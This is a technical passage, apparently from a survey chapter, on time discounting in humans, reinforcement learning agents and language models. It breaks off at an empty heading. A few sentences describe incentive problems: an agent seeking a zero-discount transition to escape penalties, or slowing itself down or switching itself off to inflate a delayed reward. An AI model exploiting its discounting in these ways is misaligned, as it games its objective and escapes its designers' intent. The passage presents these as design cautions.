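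*Instantaneous Gratification* (Harris and Laibson, 2012) removes this dependence by making the length of the present random. While the present lasts, the agent discounts exponentially. The chance that the present ends is a constant λ per unit of time, so it lasts 1/λ on average. When it ends, a new self takes control of the agent's decisions, with its own present. Each self multiplies the weight of everything after its own present by β.

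A reward after a delay t falls within the present with probability e^(−λt). Its expected weight is therefore

D(t) = δᵗ[β + (1 − β)e^(−λt)].

The weight starts at 1 and falls smoothly towards βδᵗ. The discount rate starts at −ln δ + λ(1 − β) and declines to −ln δ. If the present never ends (λ = 0) or β = 1, the function is exponential.

The table gives the weights for β = 0.7 and δ = 1.

| Average length of the present | After 1 minute | After 1 hour | After 1 day | After 1 week |
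|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.995 | 0.810 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 1 day | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.810 | 0.700 |
| 1 week | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.960 | 0.810 |

All three agents have the same β, but the last one shows little present bias in choices between an immediate reward and one tomorrow.

Harris and Laibson focus on the case where the present shrinks to an instant. Present bias still makes the agent in their model of saving spend too much by its own long-run standards, even though almost no consumption takes place in an instant. At each moment the agent spends until the last unit adds only β times as much utility as that unit would add to its future if saved. The next self does the same a moment later, and the overspending accumulates.

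A very short present also makes the agent easier to analyse. The extra weight on the present lasts only an instant, so it adds nothing to the total value of a plan. If the agent's self at each moment could commit to a plan, it would therefore rank plans as an exponential agent does. Economists can then use a single standard to judge whether the agent is better off.

Harris and Laibson also prove that if returns on savings are random, the agent has only one equilibrium in which its spending depends just on its current wealth. The usual model, which has separate periods and no randomness, can have several. As the randomness shrinks to zero, their equilibrium converges to one equilibrium of the model without randomness. This gives a reason to select that equilibrium, whereas there was no such reason for the inconsistent agents that Lattimore and Hutter studied.

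### Experiments on when present bias fades

People's present bias for money can disappear within a day. Balakrishnan, Haushofer and Jakiela (2020) tested this in *How soon is now?* with 494 participants in Nairobi. Each participant made 48 decisions about how to divide money between an earlier and a later date. For every shilling they gave up at the earlier date, they received between 1.1 and 4 shillings at the later one. The researchers paid out one randomly chosen decision for each person, and the median participant received more than four times the group's median daily spending.

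Some participants received their same-day payments as they left the session, and others at the end of the business day. All payments went to participants' phones through M-Pesa, a mobile money system, so later payments were no harder to collect than immediate ones. In earlier experiments, participants often received immediate payments in cash but had to collect or wait for later ones. They could therefore look present-biased when they only distrusted the experimenter or wanted to avoid a second trip.

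When same-day payments arrived immediately, participants discounted all later payments by an extra 7.6% to 9.8%, which gives a β between 0.902 and 0.924. When same-day payments arrived at the end of the day, the extra discount was below 1%. The difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.014 to 0.025).

These figures give a rough limit on the length of the present in Harris and Laibson's model. With β = 0.91, the extra discount after the end of the day falls below 1% only if the average present is less than about 44% of the wait. For a four-hour wait, that is about an hour and three-quarters.

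The timing of payments may explain why earlier studies disagreed about present bias. Balakrishnan and colleagues compare eight studies, including their own, that used the same method with money. In five of them, the earliest payment came, or may have come, after a short delay. Only one of those five found present bias, in people who had not yet reached their payday. In the other three, the earliest payment was immediate, and two of those found substantial present bias.

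People's choices about money may reveal little about their time preference, because they can borrow and save. Someone who took full advantage of borrowing and saving would choose to receive all the money on the later date whenever the experiment paid more interest than the market. But most participants with substantial savings sometimes split their money between the two dates even when the experiment offered over 100% interest in four weeks. Balakrishnan and colleagues also found no significant link between participants' time preferences and how short of cash they were.

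Experiments with unpleasant work avoid part of this problem, because the effort happens at a known time. Augenblick (2016) registered a study, *Short-term discounting in real-effort task*, in which 99 people chose how many tasks to do at various wages. He planned to ask them about the same work session several times as it approached. For a session on Friday afternoon, for example, he would ask on Monday morning, Wednesday afternoon and Thursday afternoon.

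In a 2018 paper on effort over short delays, Augenblick estimated that the discount factor for work falls to 0.94 after a few hours, 0.91 after a day and 0.87 after a week. Nearly half of the week's decline happens in the first few hours. If every four hours of delay multiplied the weight by 0.94, only about 7% would remain after a week.

The decline also continues after those first hours. If "a few hours" means four, a random present that fits the first and last of these estimates would last about six and a half hours on average. The formula would then predict a factor of about 0.87 after one day, lower than the 0.91 that Augenblick found. So the boundary between now and later seems more gradual for effort than the model allows. People may also find it easier to rearrange next week's commitments than today's, which would make immediate work seem more burdensome even without present bias.

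For other rewards, the present may last only minutes. In a 2007 experiment by Samuel McClure and colleagues, thirsty people strongly preferred a drink now to a larger one in five minutes, but they were much more patient when choosing between a drink in 20 minutes and a larger one in 25.

A designer who wants a program to predict human choices therefore cannot copy an estimate of β without also specifying how long the present lasts. If the program takes ten steps a second and its present lasts one step, it will treat a reward a fifth of a second away as "later". For people in the Nairobi experiment, "later" began somewhere between leaving the session and the end of the day.

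### The length of a step

How quickly an exponential agent discounts rewards in real time also depends on the length of a step, because designers usually state the discount factor per step. With γ = 0.99, a reward loses half its weight over 69 steps, which take 69 seconds at one step per second and 6.9 seconds at ten. A reward 60 seconds away has a weight of 0.55 for the slower agent and 0.002 for the faster one.

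The remedy is to fix the discounting per second and work out γ from it. If the length of a step changes from Δ to Δ′, the new factor is

γ′ = γ^(Δ′/Δ).

If the agent takes ten steps a second instead of one, a discount factor of 0.99 becomes 0.99^0.1 ≈ 0.999. The half-life is about 690 steps, which is still 69 seconds. Under hyperbolic discounting, the designer would divide k by ten. Under quasi-hyperbolic discounting, the designer would raise only δ to the power 0.1. The factor β applies once, however many steps there are, but the designer has to keep the present the same length in seconds.

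Rewards may need adjusting too. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step while it is moving and gains 50 points when it reaches its goal, 20 seconds away. At one step per second and γ = 0.99, the journey costs about 18 points and the goal is worth about 41, so the robot goes. At ten steps per second, with γ corrected, the goal is still worth about 41 but the journey costs about 181, so the robot stays where it is. The designer has to reduce the cost to 0.1 points per step and leave the reward for arriving unchanged.

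Even with these corrections, very short steps cause problems for Q-learning, a common method in reinforcement learning. A Q-learning program estimates the value of each action, assuming it will act as well as possible afterwards. The shorter the step, the less difference one action makes.

If a situation is worth 50 points and steering the wrong way loses 1 point per second, then with time steps of one second, the right action is worth 50 and the wrong one 49. With steps of a hundredth of a second, the wrong action is worth 49.99, and a small error in the estimates can make it look better than the right one. As the steps shrink to zero, the two values become equal, and the estimates contain no information about which action to choose.

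Corentin Tallec, Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, proved that, for this reason, Q-learning has no meaningful counterpart in continuous time. They also found that programs combining Q-learning with neural networks failed when the steps were very short. To solve this, they estimate the value of the situation separately from the advantage of each action, and measure that advantage per unit of time. In the steering example, the right action has an advantage of 1 point per second at either speed.

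Short steps also make random exploration less effective. Suppose a program learns by moving left or right at random at one metre per second. If it chooses a direction once a second, it will typically be about 10 metres from its starting point after 100 seconds. If it chooses 100 times a second, most of the movements cancel out and it will typically be only about 1 metre away. It may then never discover a reward 10 metres away, however little it discounts future rewards.

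### Actions that take different amounts of time

In many tasks, some actions take longer than others. A robot might choose between a delivery that takes three seconds and earns 10 points and one that takes six seconds and earns 12. If each delivery counts as one step and γ = 0.9, the deliveries are worth 9 and 10.8 points, so the robot chooses the longer one. If γ = 0.9 applies to each second, they are worth about 7.3 and 6.4 points, so it chooses the shorter one.

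The usual solution is to discount the rewards that follow an action taking τ seconds by γ^τ. This matters for a program that can either look something up in a second or start a calculation that takes an hour. If both count as one step, the program has no reason to avoid the wait unless its rewards include a penalty for it.

Martha White (2017), in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, allows the discount factor to depend on the whole transition, meaning the situation the agent is in, the action it takes and the situation that follows. The return is then

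Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₁Gₜ₊₁,

where γₜ₊₁ is the factor for the transition that has just taken place. To find the weight of a later reward, the agent multiplies the factors of all the transitions before it. After three transitions with factors of 0.99, 0.9 and 0.99, the next reward has a weight of about 0.88.

A discount factor of zero marks the end of a task. Suppose a program repeatedly practises parking a car in one continuous simulation. If the designer sets the factor to zero whenever the car is parked, rewards from the next attempt do not affect the value of the current one. The designer can then use the same formula for tasks that end and tasks that continue forever.

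These changing factors don't make an agent inconsistent as long as the factor for each transition stays fixed. Gan and colleagues' agent planned to wait for 110 points at step 4 instead of taking 100 at step 3, but it gave up that plan because its factor dropped from 0.95 to 0.75. If the factor for the transition from step 3 to step 4 had always been 0.75, the agent would have preferred the 100 points from the start.

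In Gan and colleagues' model, the discount factor depends on when the agent makes its judgment, and the agent applies that factor to everything that follows. They compare this to a person who thinks little about the future when young and more about it with age. This person may know that their outlook will change but still be drawn to immediate rewards.

A discount factor that depends on the agent's actions can create a new incentive. If the agent expects to lose 5 points at every later step, it will look for a transition with a factor of zero, because that removes those losses from its sum. If it expects to gain points, it will avoid such transitions. A designer who uses a low factor only to mark a slow action or the end of a practice run should check that the agent cannot use it to escape a penalty.

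### Pauses, copies and changes of speed

Operators can pause a program for a year and restart it exactly where it stopped. An agent that counts only its own steps treats that year as no delay. Suppose it discounts by 10% per year of running time and can have 100 points now or 105 after the pause. It waits for the 105. If it discounted by calendar time instead, the 105 points would be worth 94.5 to it now, and it would take the 100.

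The right clock depends on the reason for discounting. If γ allows for the chance that the machine will fail while it is running, time spent switched off may not need to count. If γ allows for the chance that people will no longer need the result, that time should count. A designer who wants to allow for both has to use both clocks.

Faster hardware has the same effect as a shorter step. An agent that discounts by 1% per step becomes ten times as impatient in real time if its operators run it ten times as fast, although its code has not changed. Two copies running at different speeds can therefore make different choices. Suppose each can have 10 points now or 15 points in 30 seconds. A copy that takes one step per second values the later reward at about 11.1 points and waits. A copy running ten times as fast values it at about 0.7 points and takes the 10 points now.

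If an agent can control its own speed, counting steps also gives it a reason to slow down. Suppose it has γ = 0.9999 and expects 100 points in an hour, whatever it does until then. At one step per second, the reward is 3,600 steps away and worth about 70 points. At one step every ten seconds, it is 360 steps away and worth about 96. If the agent could switch itself off until the reward arrived, the reward would be worth almost the full 100. The agent gains nothing real by slowing down, and it might miss a chance to do something useful in the meantime.

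Measuring delays in seconds removes this incentive and lets copies that run at different speeds agree, but only if each copy has a reliable clock. If operators restore an agent from a month-old backup and it calculates the time from its own stored count, its estimate will be a month behind. An agent that discounts exponentially and measures delays from the present will still rank future rewards correctly if it knows how far away they are, but an agent whose discount weights depend on its age or the date will not.

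### Language models without a clock

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It learns from text that ends at some date, and people may use it months or years later. Its parameters don't record how much time has passed since that date. It can get the current date if the operator includes it in the model's input or gives the model access to a clock.

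The same applies to time that passes during a conversation. If messages carry no timestamps, a reply sent after a week can look the same as one sent after a few seconds. Counting tokens does not show how much time has passed, because a model may produce 1,000 tokens in a few seconds and then wait days for an answer. A date given only at the start of a long task also becomes inaccurate as the work goes on.

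An agent can make some choices without knowing the date. Suppose a program built on a language model has to choose between 10 points on 1 March and 12 points on 1 June. If it discounts exponentially, the only timing that matters is the 92 days between the rewards, so it will make the same choice on any day before March.

Under hyperbolic discounting, a mistake about the date can change the program's choice. Suppose the discount function is D(t) = 1/(1 + 0.01t), with t in days. On 1 January, the 10 points in March are 59 days away and worth about 6.3 points, while the 12 points in June are 151 days away and worth about 4.8, so the program should choose the March reward. If it believes the date is a year earlier, it will think the rewards are 424 and 516 days away, value them at about 1.91 and 1.95 points, and choose the June reward. A model that assumed the present is when its training text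 ends would make this kind of error, and an observer could mistake the error for patience.

When one option is available immediately, even a program that discounts exponentially has to know how far away the other is. For example, it can't compare 10 points now with 12 points on 1 March unless it knows the current date. A developer can supply this information by stating each delay directly, or by attaching the current time to every message and tool result, as long as the model takes those times into account.

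## Discounting that comes from how the future is represented

A program that predicts distant rewards badly can look impatient even if it gives every moment equal weight, just as one that is wrong about the date can look more patient than it is. *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2017) calls this apparent impatience as-if discounting, and compares it to a driver who hits a pothole after misjudging it as small from a distance. The driver cares about the damage and would have braked earlier with a better view. The paper uses "myopia" to mean this poor foresight, whereas AI researchers often call an agent myopic if its objective leaves out the distant future.

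### Noisy forecasts

Suppose an agent wants as much total reward as possible and has no pure time preference. A reward with true value u will arrive after a delay t, but the agent does not know u. In Gabaix and Laibson's model, it estimates the value in three steps:

1. It simulates the future and gets s = u + ε. The error ε is zero on average, and its variance is σ_ε²t, so it grows in proportion to the delay.
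2. It recalls what rewards of this kind are usually worth. This prior belief has mean μ and variance σᵤ².
3. It combines the two by Bayes' rule. If both are normally distributed, the best estimate is a weighted average of s and μ, with more weight on whichever is more precise. The weight on the simulation is σᵤ²/(σᵤ² + σ_ε²t).

Dividing the top and bottom of that fraction by σᵤ² gives

D(t) = 1/(1 + αt), where α = σ_ε²/σᵤ².

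The agent's estimate is therefore μ + D(t)(s − μ). The simulation errors average to zero, so its mean estimate of a reward worth u is μ + D(t)(u − μ). If μ is zero, this is D(t)u, the value a hyperbolic agent would give the reward.

With α = 0.1 a year, a reward ten years away has a weight of one half, and one 30 years away has a weight of one quarter. The as-if discount rate starts at 10% a year and falls to 5% after ten years and 2.5% after 30. Gabaix and Laibson prove that an observer who knew the true rewards and fitted a discount function to the agent's choices would recover this curve. The observer would wrongly conclude that the agent cares less about later rewards.

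Discounting is exactly hyperbolic only if the variance of the noise grows linearly with delay. If the variance grows more and more slowly, the as-if discount rate still declines with delay. If the noise is the same at every future delay and zero in the present, discounting is quasi-hyperbolic with δ = 1. A constant discount factor requires the variance to grow exponentially, which Gabaix and Laibson consider unrealistic.

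The model also depends on the prior mean being close to zero. If μ is 1 and α is 0.1 a year, a reward of 3 points that is ten years away seems worth 2 points, which looks like discounting. But a reward of 0.5 points at the same distance seems worth 0.75, so the agent overvalues it because it is distant. Gabaix and Laibson expect prior means near zero because good and bad events are both common, and because even a pleasant event uses up time that could go to something else. Where the prior mean is not near zero, noise pulls an agent's estimates towards that mean, and the agent may seem to prefer later rewards.

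The same arithmetic explains why the driver hits the pothole. Suppose the driver would lose 2 points by swerving and 4 by hitting the pothole, but expects to lose only 1 from a typical pothole. If the prior variance is 1 and the noise variance is 9, the driver's simulation gets a weight of one tenth. The average estimate of the damage is then 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 points, so the driver stays on course. Staying on course is the right decision given what the driver knows, although it loses 2 more points than swerving would.

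### Reversals without a wish for commitment

Suppose the agent with α = 0.1 a year can have 10 points, or 15 points ten years later. When the two rewards are 20 and 30 years away, it values them on average at about 3.3 and 3.75 points and chooses the later one. When the 10 points are available immediately, it knows their value exactly, but it values the 15 points, which are ten years away, at 7.5 on average, so it usually takes the 10.

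A hyperbolic agent would switch in the same way, but here the agent has received new information. Its simulation of the earlier reward has become exact while its simulation of the later one is still noisy. The switch is therefore compatible with time consistency.

A sophisticated hyperbolic agent foresees the switch and would give up some reward to bind itself against it. An agent with noisy forecasts has no reason to restrict its later options, because it expects its later self to have the same goal and better information. It also cannot predict the switch without knowing the true rewards, because its current estimate is already its best guess of its later estimate.

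Gabaix and Laibson point out that markets offer few products whose main purpose is to restrict the buyer's later choices. In experiments, most researchers have found that people have only a weak desire for commitment and are willing to pay little for it. This evidence fits their model, but it fits naive hyperbolic discounting equally well, because naive agents think they will keep to their plans without being restricted.

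Gabaix and Laibson separate these explanations by the effects of experience. A naive hyperbolic agent that keeps abandoning its plans may eventually notice and start to want commitment, but its discounting stays the same. An agent with noisy forecasts discounts less as its forecasts improve, and it never wants commitment.

Some evidence supports the second pattern. Gabaix and Laibson describe experiments by Tommy Blanchard and Benjamin Hayden in which monkeys discounted rewards by about 10% per second in an abstract on-screen task, but very little in a task with similar timing that resembled foraging. Alex Imas and colleagues asked people to divide work between the present and a later date, and those who first had an hour to think chose more patiently. People with higher IQ scores also tend to be more patient, though that correlation could have other causes.

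### Current rewards as a guide to later ones

People often judge what they will enjoy later by what they enjoy now. In one extension of the model, part of a reward's value persists over time and part is momentary. The agent knows the current value exactly but cannot tell how much of it will last, so it estimates the later value from the current one.

With a prior mean of zero, the agent's estimate of a later reward can be written as

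πu₀ + (1 − π)D(t)s,

where u₀ is the current value and π is the weight on it. Suppose a shopper is estimating how much they will enjoy a meal next week. Half of the variation in the meal's value is permanent, half is momentary, and the simulation noise has the same variance as the value itself. Then π is about 0.29 and D is 0.6. If the meal will really be worth 4 points, a shopper who would value it at 10 points now gives an average estimate of about 4.6. A shopper who would value it at nothing now gives an average estimate of about 1.7.

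Psychologists use the term "projection bias" for this influence of current feelings on predictions. In the model, it can be the best use of limited information, and it is a mistake only if the agent overestimates how long current values last. A noisier simulation makes the agent rely more on the present and discount the future more, so projection bias and discounting tend to occur together.

In another extension, the agent has a limited capacity for simulation and ignores any part of a future event that it has not simulated. Suppose an event has 20 parts, simulating one part takes one step per year of delay, and the agent has 40 steps available. It can simulate all 20 parts of an event two years away, ten at four years, and two at 20 years. On average, it therefore weights the event's true value by 1, 0.5 and 0.1 at those delays. A planning program with a fixed computing budget could discount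 in this way even if its designer set γ to 1.

### Averaging over an unknown risk

An agent can also discount hyperbolically when it predicts a reward's size perfectly but does not know how likely the reward is to survive. *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates* (Sozou, 1998) starts from a hazard rate λ, the chance per unit of time that the reward is lost. If λ is constant and known, the reward survives a delay t with probability e^(−λt), so the agent discounts exponentially.

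If the agent does not know λ, it has to average these exponential curves, weighting each by how probable it thinks that hazard rate is. Suppose its belief about λ has the density (1/k)e^(−λ/k), so that low hazards are the most likely and the mean is k. The reward's probability of surviving is then

D(t) = ∫₀^∞ (1/k)e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) × 1/(1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt).

A simpler case shows why the discount rate falls. Suppose the yearly risk of losing the reward is either 1% or 20%, with equal probability. The average chance of surviving the first year is 89.5%, so the weight on the reward falls by 10.5%. Between years 20 and 21, the weight falls by only about 1.3%, because a reward that has lasted 20 years almost certainly faces the lower risk. Averaging across a group of people who each discount at a different constant rate also gives a declining rate.

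People's impatience may partly reflect their own beliefs about how risk changes with delay. Luhmann and Bixter (2014), in *Subjective Hazard Rates Rationalize "Irrational" Temporal Preferences*, argue that shifts in patience that look irrational can be reasonable given those beliefs.

Sozou's result does not explain why people abandon their plans. *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2005) gives the example of a person who decides in February to spend seven hours on a tax return on April 1 instead of eight hours on April 15. As April 1 approaches, the person is tempted to put it off. But if the person discounts because the task might disappear, then its not having disappeared is evidence that the hazard is low. The person should therefore discount the later date less than before and has no new reason to delay.

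This follows from the formula. After a reward has survived for s days, the agent's expected hazard falls from k to k/(1 + ks). In the earlier choice between 10 points on day 10 and 15 points on day 11, with k = 1 a day, the agent on day 0 values the 15 points 1.375 times as much as the 10. By day 10 its expected hazard has fallen to 1/11 a day, so it values the 15 points at 13.75, still 1.375 times as much as the 10. Dasgupta and Maskin say that such a person should become even more determined to keep to the plan, whereas in this calculation the ratio stays the same. The agent does not switch in either case.

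Miller and Yampolskiy's agent, which rewrote its code on day 0, ends up with the same weights. But this agent has a reason to become more patient, because it has evidence that the world is safer than it first estimated.

Dasgupta and Maskin attribute preference reversals to uncertainty about when a reward will arrive. In their example, a blackbird can watch either a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush, but not both. The raspberries are worth 10 points and should ripen by day 10, and the blackberries are worth 13 points and should ripen by day 15. Either might ripen early, with a 5% probability for each day before its expected date. Crows might also eat the fruit first, at a hazard rate of 0.1 a day.

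On day 0 the blackberries are worth about 5.8 points to the bird and the raspberries about 5.0. If neither has ripened by day 8, the blackberries are worth about 8.1 and the raspberries about 8.3, so the bird gains by switching to the raspberries. Much of the blackberries' initial value came from the chance that they would ripen early, and most of that chance has gone by day 8. Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that evolution gave animals urges suited to such situations, and that these urges mislead them when rewards are timed unusually, as in many experiments.

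### A learning agent with many discount factors

In *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) build Sozou's idea into a reinforcement learning agent. They show that any policy has the same value under hyperbolic discounting in a safe environment as it has without discounting in an environment with an unknown hazard. The hazard is set at random at the start of each run and stays constant throughout it. A designer could therefore train an agent in a safe simulation and use the discount function to prepare it for risks it will meet later.

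Hyperbolic discounting doesn't fit the usual learning rule, Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁, which works only if each step multiplies all later rewards by the same factor. Fedus and colleagues therefore train one neural network to estimate each action's value under many different discount factors. Each estimate follows the usual rule with its own γ. The agent then approximates the hyperbolic value with a weighted sum of the estimates.

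The method works because a hyperbola is an average of exponential curves. The average of γᵗ over all values of γ from 0 to 1 is 1/(1 + t), the hyperbola with k = 1. For other values of k, each γ gets a weight proportional to γ^(1/k − 1). With k = 0.05 this is γ¹⁹, so factors close to 1 get most of the weight. The result is not an exact hyperbola because the network can use only a limited number of factors, and learning may become unstable if any of them is too close to 1.

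Fedus and colleagues first tested the agent in a task called Pathworld, where it chooses one path and follows it to the end. Path i is i² steps long and gives a reward of i points. They trained the agent without any hazard, then compared its estimates with the true values of the paths when the hazard varied from run to run. With k = 0.05, path 4 is worth 4/(1 + 0.05 × 16) ≈ 2.2 points and path 10 is worth 10/(1 + 0.05 × 100) ≈ 1.7.

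An exponential agent with γ = 0.975 also picks the best path, but it values path 10 at only about 0.8 points. It would choose badly if the shorter paths were closed and the remaining choice depended on that estimate. The mean squared error across paths was 0.002 for the hyperbolic agent and at least 0.566 for the exponential agents.

The hyperbolic agent's advantage was less reliable when its belief about the hazard was wrong. Fedus and colleagues say that hyperbolic agents with the wrong k generally still did better than exponential agents. But of the three wrong values they tried, only k = 0.1 gave a lower error (0.493) than the best exponential agent, while the other two gave 0.814 and 1.281. When the true hazards followed a uniform distribution, the hyperbolic agent had an error of 0.235, against 0.266 for γ = 0.975 and 4.029 for γ = 0.99. The main benefit may be that the designer does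 not have to find one good γ.

They then added the method to Rainbow, a strong program for playing Atari games, and the modified program scored higher than the original in 14 of 19 games. To find out why, they built another version that learned values for many discount factors but chose its actions with a single fixed γ, and it did nearly as well. The improvement therefore seems to come from what the network learns by predicting rewards over several horizons, with little added by acting on hyperbolic values. This is unsurprising, because Atari games do not expose a program to the unknown, constant hazard that would justify hyperbolic discounting.

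Pathworld also leaves out the problem that Dasgupta and Maskin identified, because the agent makes only one decision. In a longer task, an agent that starts with k = 0.05 and survives 100 steps should reduce k to about 0.008, because its survival is evidence of a lower hazard. If it keeps applying the original hyperbola at every step, it ignores this evidence and may abandon good plans. Fedus and colleagues also note that the hazard may depend on what the agent does, which a fixed discount function cannot represent.

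### Changing only the description of time

In some human experiments, the rewards and dates stay the same and only the way people think about time changes. In *Four Score and Seven Years from Now*, Read, Frederick and colleagues (2005) found that people discount much less when a question gives a date, such as "on October 17", than when it gives the equivalent delay, such as "in six months". Dates also made the discount function look much less hyperbolic. In the paper's 2004 working version, Read, Orsel and colleagues reported four experiments in which people either chose between two options or named the amount that would make the options equal to them. They found hyperbolic discounting only when they described time as a delay.

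Risk and growing wealth cannot explain this difference, because they depend on when the reward arrives, not on how the question describes that time. In *Nailing down the perceptual explanation of the date/delay effect in temporal discounting*, Bröder and Krauß (2026) accept that discounting itself may be rational if waiting increases the risk of losing a reward, but say that effects like this one are harder to reconcile with rational choice. An estimate of a person's discount function from survey answers therefore also includes the effect of the wording.

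People may discount hyperbolically because they misjudge how long delays are. Kim and Zauberman (2009) distinguish theories in which people discount the value of rewards at different rates from theories in which they perceive the delays inaccurately. Gal Zauberman and colleagues tested the second idea in *Discounting Time and Time Discounting* (2009). They asked people how long various future periods felt, and the estimates increased too little as the periods got longer. People discounted hyperbolically over calendar time but at a roughly constant rate over perceived time.

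A constant discount rate can produce hyperbolic discounting if perceived time grows logarithmically with actual time. Suppose a delay of t years feels like 10 × ln(1 + 0.1t) years, so that 10 years feel like about 6.9 and 30 years feel like about 13.9. If a person discounts perceived time exponentially at a rate of 0.1 a year, the weights are e^(−0.69) = 0.5 and e^(−1.39) = 0.25. The hyperbola 1/(1 + 0.1t) gives the same weights, so we cannot tell from choices alone whether the weights come from noisy forecasts, unknown risk or compressed time.

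Compressed time explains only why the discount rate declines. The person in this example still discounts perceived time at 0.1 a year, perhaps because of risk or a real preference. If they learned to judge delays correctly but kept that rate, they would become less patient, giving a reward 30 years away a weight of about 0.05 instead of 0.25.

### Feeling connected to a later self

In *On Intertemporal Selfishness* (2011), Daniel Bartels and Oleg Urminsky tested whether people are more patient when they expect to remain the same person. In one experiment, students about to graduate read either that graduation greatly changes a person's identity or that identity stays stable. Those who read about change were more likely to choose a smaller gift certificate soon over a larger one in a year.

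This fits Parfit's idea that concern for a later self may depend on psychological links with it. But it differs from the other mechanisms in this section, because the students may have cared less about the person who would receive the certificate without becoming worse at predicting what it would be worth. If graduation really does change people, a student with perfect foresight could be just as impatient. The experiment shows that beliefs about identity can influence patience, but it doesn't show that impatience is a forecasting error.

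### Languages that mark the future

Keith Chen (2013), in *The Effect of Language on Economic Behavior*, proposed that grammar affects how distant the future seems. English speakers normally have to mark a prediction about tomorrow's weather as future, as in "it will rain", while German speakers can use the present tense. Chen suggested that speakers who regularly distinguish the future from the present in their grammar care less about the future.

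He compared households in the same country with similar incomes, education and family structures. Those who spoke languages that do not require future marking were about 31% more likely to have saved in a given year. They also retired with more wealth and were less likely to smoke.

These comparisons treat languages as independent, although many have a common ancestor. German, Dutch and Swedish speakers, for example, may share both saving habits and grammar because their cultures have a common history. If so, the three languages provide less evidence than three unrelated ones would.

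Seán Roberts, James Winters and Chen himself (2015) took this into account in *Future Tense and Economic Decisions*. The correlation generally weakened, and it was no longer statistically significant when they applied the strictest controls for shared history and geography to data on individuals. It survived several other tests, so they did not rule out an effect. They recommended experiments and case studies over further comparisons between countries. For now, the evidence that grammar makes people impatient is much weaker than the evidence that the wording of a question does.

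### Testing an artificial agent

Researchers can test an artificial agent for as-if discounting by improving its predictions while leaving its objective unchanged. If the agent averages ten simulations with independent errors instead of running one, the variance of its forecasting error falls to a tenth. In the earlier example, α drops from 0.1 to 0.01 a year, and the weight of a reward ten years away rises from 0.5 to about 0.91. An agent that discounts because its designer set a low γ would keep the same weights. The errors must be independent because ten runs of the same faulty model will repeat its mistakes.

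The test also needs rewards whose true value the researchers know, some better than the agent would normally expect and some worse. Better forecasts lower the agent's estimates of distant rewards that it had overvalued, so a test that used only those rewards could make the agent seem to become less patient. Researchers should improve the forecasts by giving the agent more information or computing time rather than by retraining it, which might also change its preferences.

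Discounting that comes from risk responds differently to better information, which can make an agent more or less patient. If an agent that is unsure of the hazard learns that it is 1% a year, a reward ten years away has a weight of about 0.90. If it learns that the hazard is 20% a year, the weight is about 0.11. Researchers should therefore ask what risks the agent expects or guarantee that the reward will arrive.

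An agent can discount the future for several reasons at once. Suppose an agent gives a reward ten years away a weight of 0.4. When researchers tell it exactly what the reward will be worth and guarantee delivery, the weight rises to 0.7. If the agent believes them and understands the delay, poor foresight and risk explain the difference between the two weights. The remaining discount, about 3.5% a year, is evidence of a preference in the agent's objective.

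## Time preferences measured in language models

Researchers have to infer a language model's time preference from its answers, because no one programs a discount function for money into it. Most use a method from psychology. They ask the model to choose between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger sum later, and vary the amounts and delays until its choice changes.

### From choices to a discount function

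Suppose a model takes $1,000 now over any sum below $1,250 in a year, and waits for any sum above that. It then treats $1,250 in a year as equal to $1,000 now. If the value of money is proportional to the amount, the weight on a one-year delay is 1,000/1,250 = 0.8. Researchers repeat this for other delays and fit a curve to the weights.

A single indifference point cannot show whether a model's discounting is hyperbolic or exponential. A hyperbolic curve with k ≈ 0.021 a month and an exponential curve with a discount factor of about 0.98 a month both give a weight of 0.8 after 12 months. After 60 months, the amount equivalent to $1,000 today is $2,250 on the hyperbolic curve and about $3,050 on the exponential curve.

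A model may also switch back and forth. It might refuse to wait for $1,200, wait for $1,300, and refuse again at $1,400. Researchers can then fit an S-shaped curve to the share of times it waits at each amount, and use the amount where that share is one half.

*EconEvals* (2025) gives models a choice between $100 now and a larger sum after a month, six months, a year or five years. Because some models favour whichever option comes first, it repeats each question 20 times and swaps the order of the options in half of the trials. A separate test states an interest rate and checks whether the model can apply it. At 5%, the model should choose any amount above $105 in a year over $100 now. If a model fails this test, its answers without a stated rate are hard to interpret as a preference.

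### Hyperbolic curves and disorderly answers

In 2025, researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a choice between $1,000 now and 0.5 to 30 times that sum after 1 to 60 months. A hyperbola fitted its answers closely, while an exponential curve fitted them badly. Across several models, the hyperbolic fit improved with model size and the exponential fit got worse. This trend covers only models whose answers produced a consistent curve, because the researchers left the others out of the main analysis.

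They concluded that larger models place considerable weight on the future, but this can't be inferred from the shape of a discount curve alone. A hyperbola with k = 0.5 a month gives a reward 60 months away a weight of about 3%, while an exponential curve with a factor of 0.99 a month gives it 55%. The hyperbola may give more weight than the exponential only at delays much longer than the five years they tested.

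Some people in Halevy's experiment kept to their plans although their preferences were not stationary. A language model is less likely to do so. If its parameters stay the same and the prompt states only delays, it will apply the same rule next year as it does today. It could still keep to a plan if the prompt reminded it of its earlier choice.

Other results look less human. *Artificial Finance* (2025) compared seven models with people in 53 countries, using the quasi-hyperbolic factors β and δ, and the models clustered at the patient end of both scales. But four models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek, had a δ above 1, and Gemini had a median β of 1.13. Values above 1 imply that a model would rather receive the same sum later. The paper states that a δ above 1 makes no economic sense and suggests that the answers may not come from coherent reasoning. This criticism is fair for money, because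 anyone who wants money later can take it now and keep it, but a factor above 1 for utility would be unusual without being contradictory.

Fitting a discount function also assumes that a model has coherent preferences. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' choices satisfy the axioms of expected-utility theory, such as transitivity. Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that answered immediately. Tak and colleagues argue that economic experiments on models that answer immediately lack a sound basis. They add that even models that reasoned first represented the declining value of money only to a limited extent.

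### Telling a model to be patient

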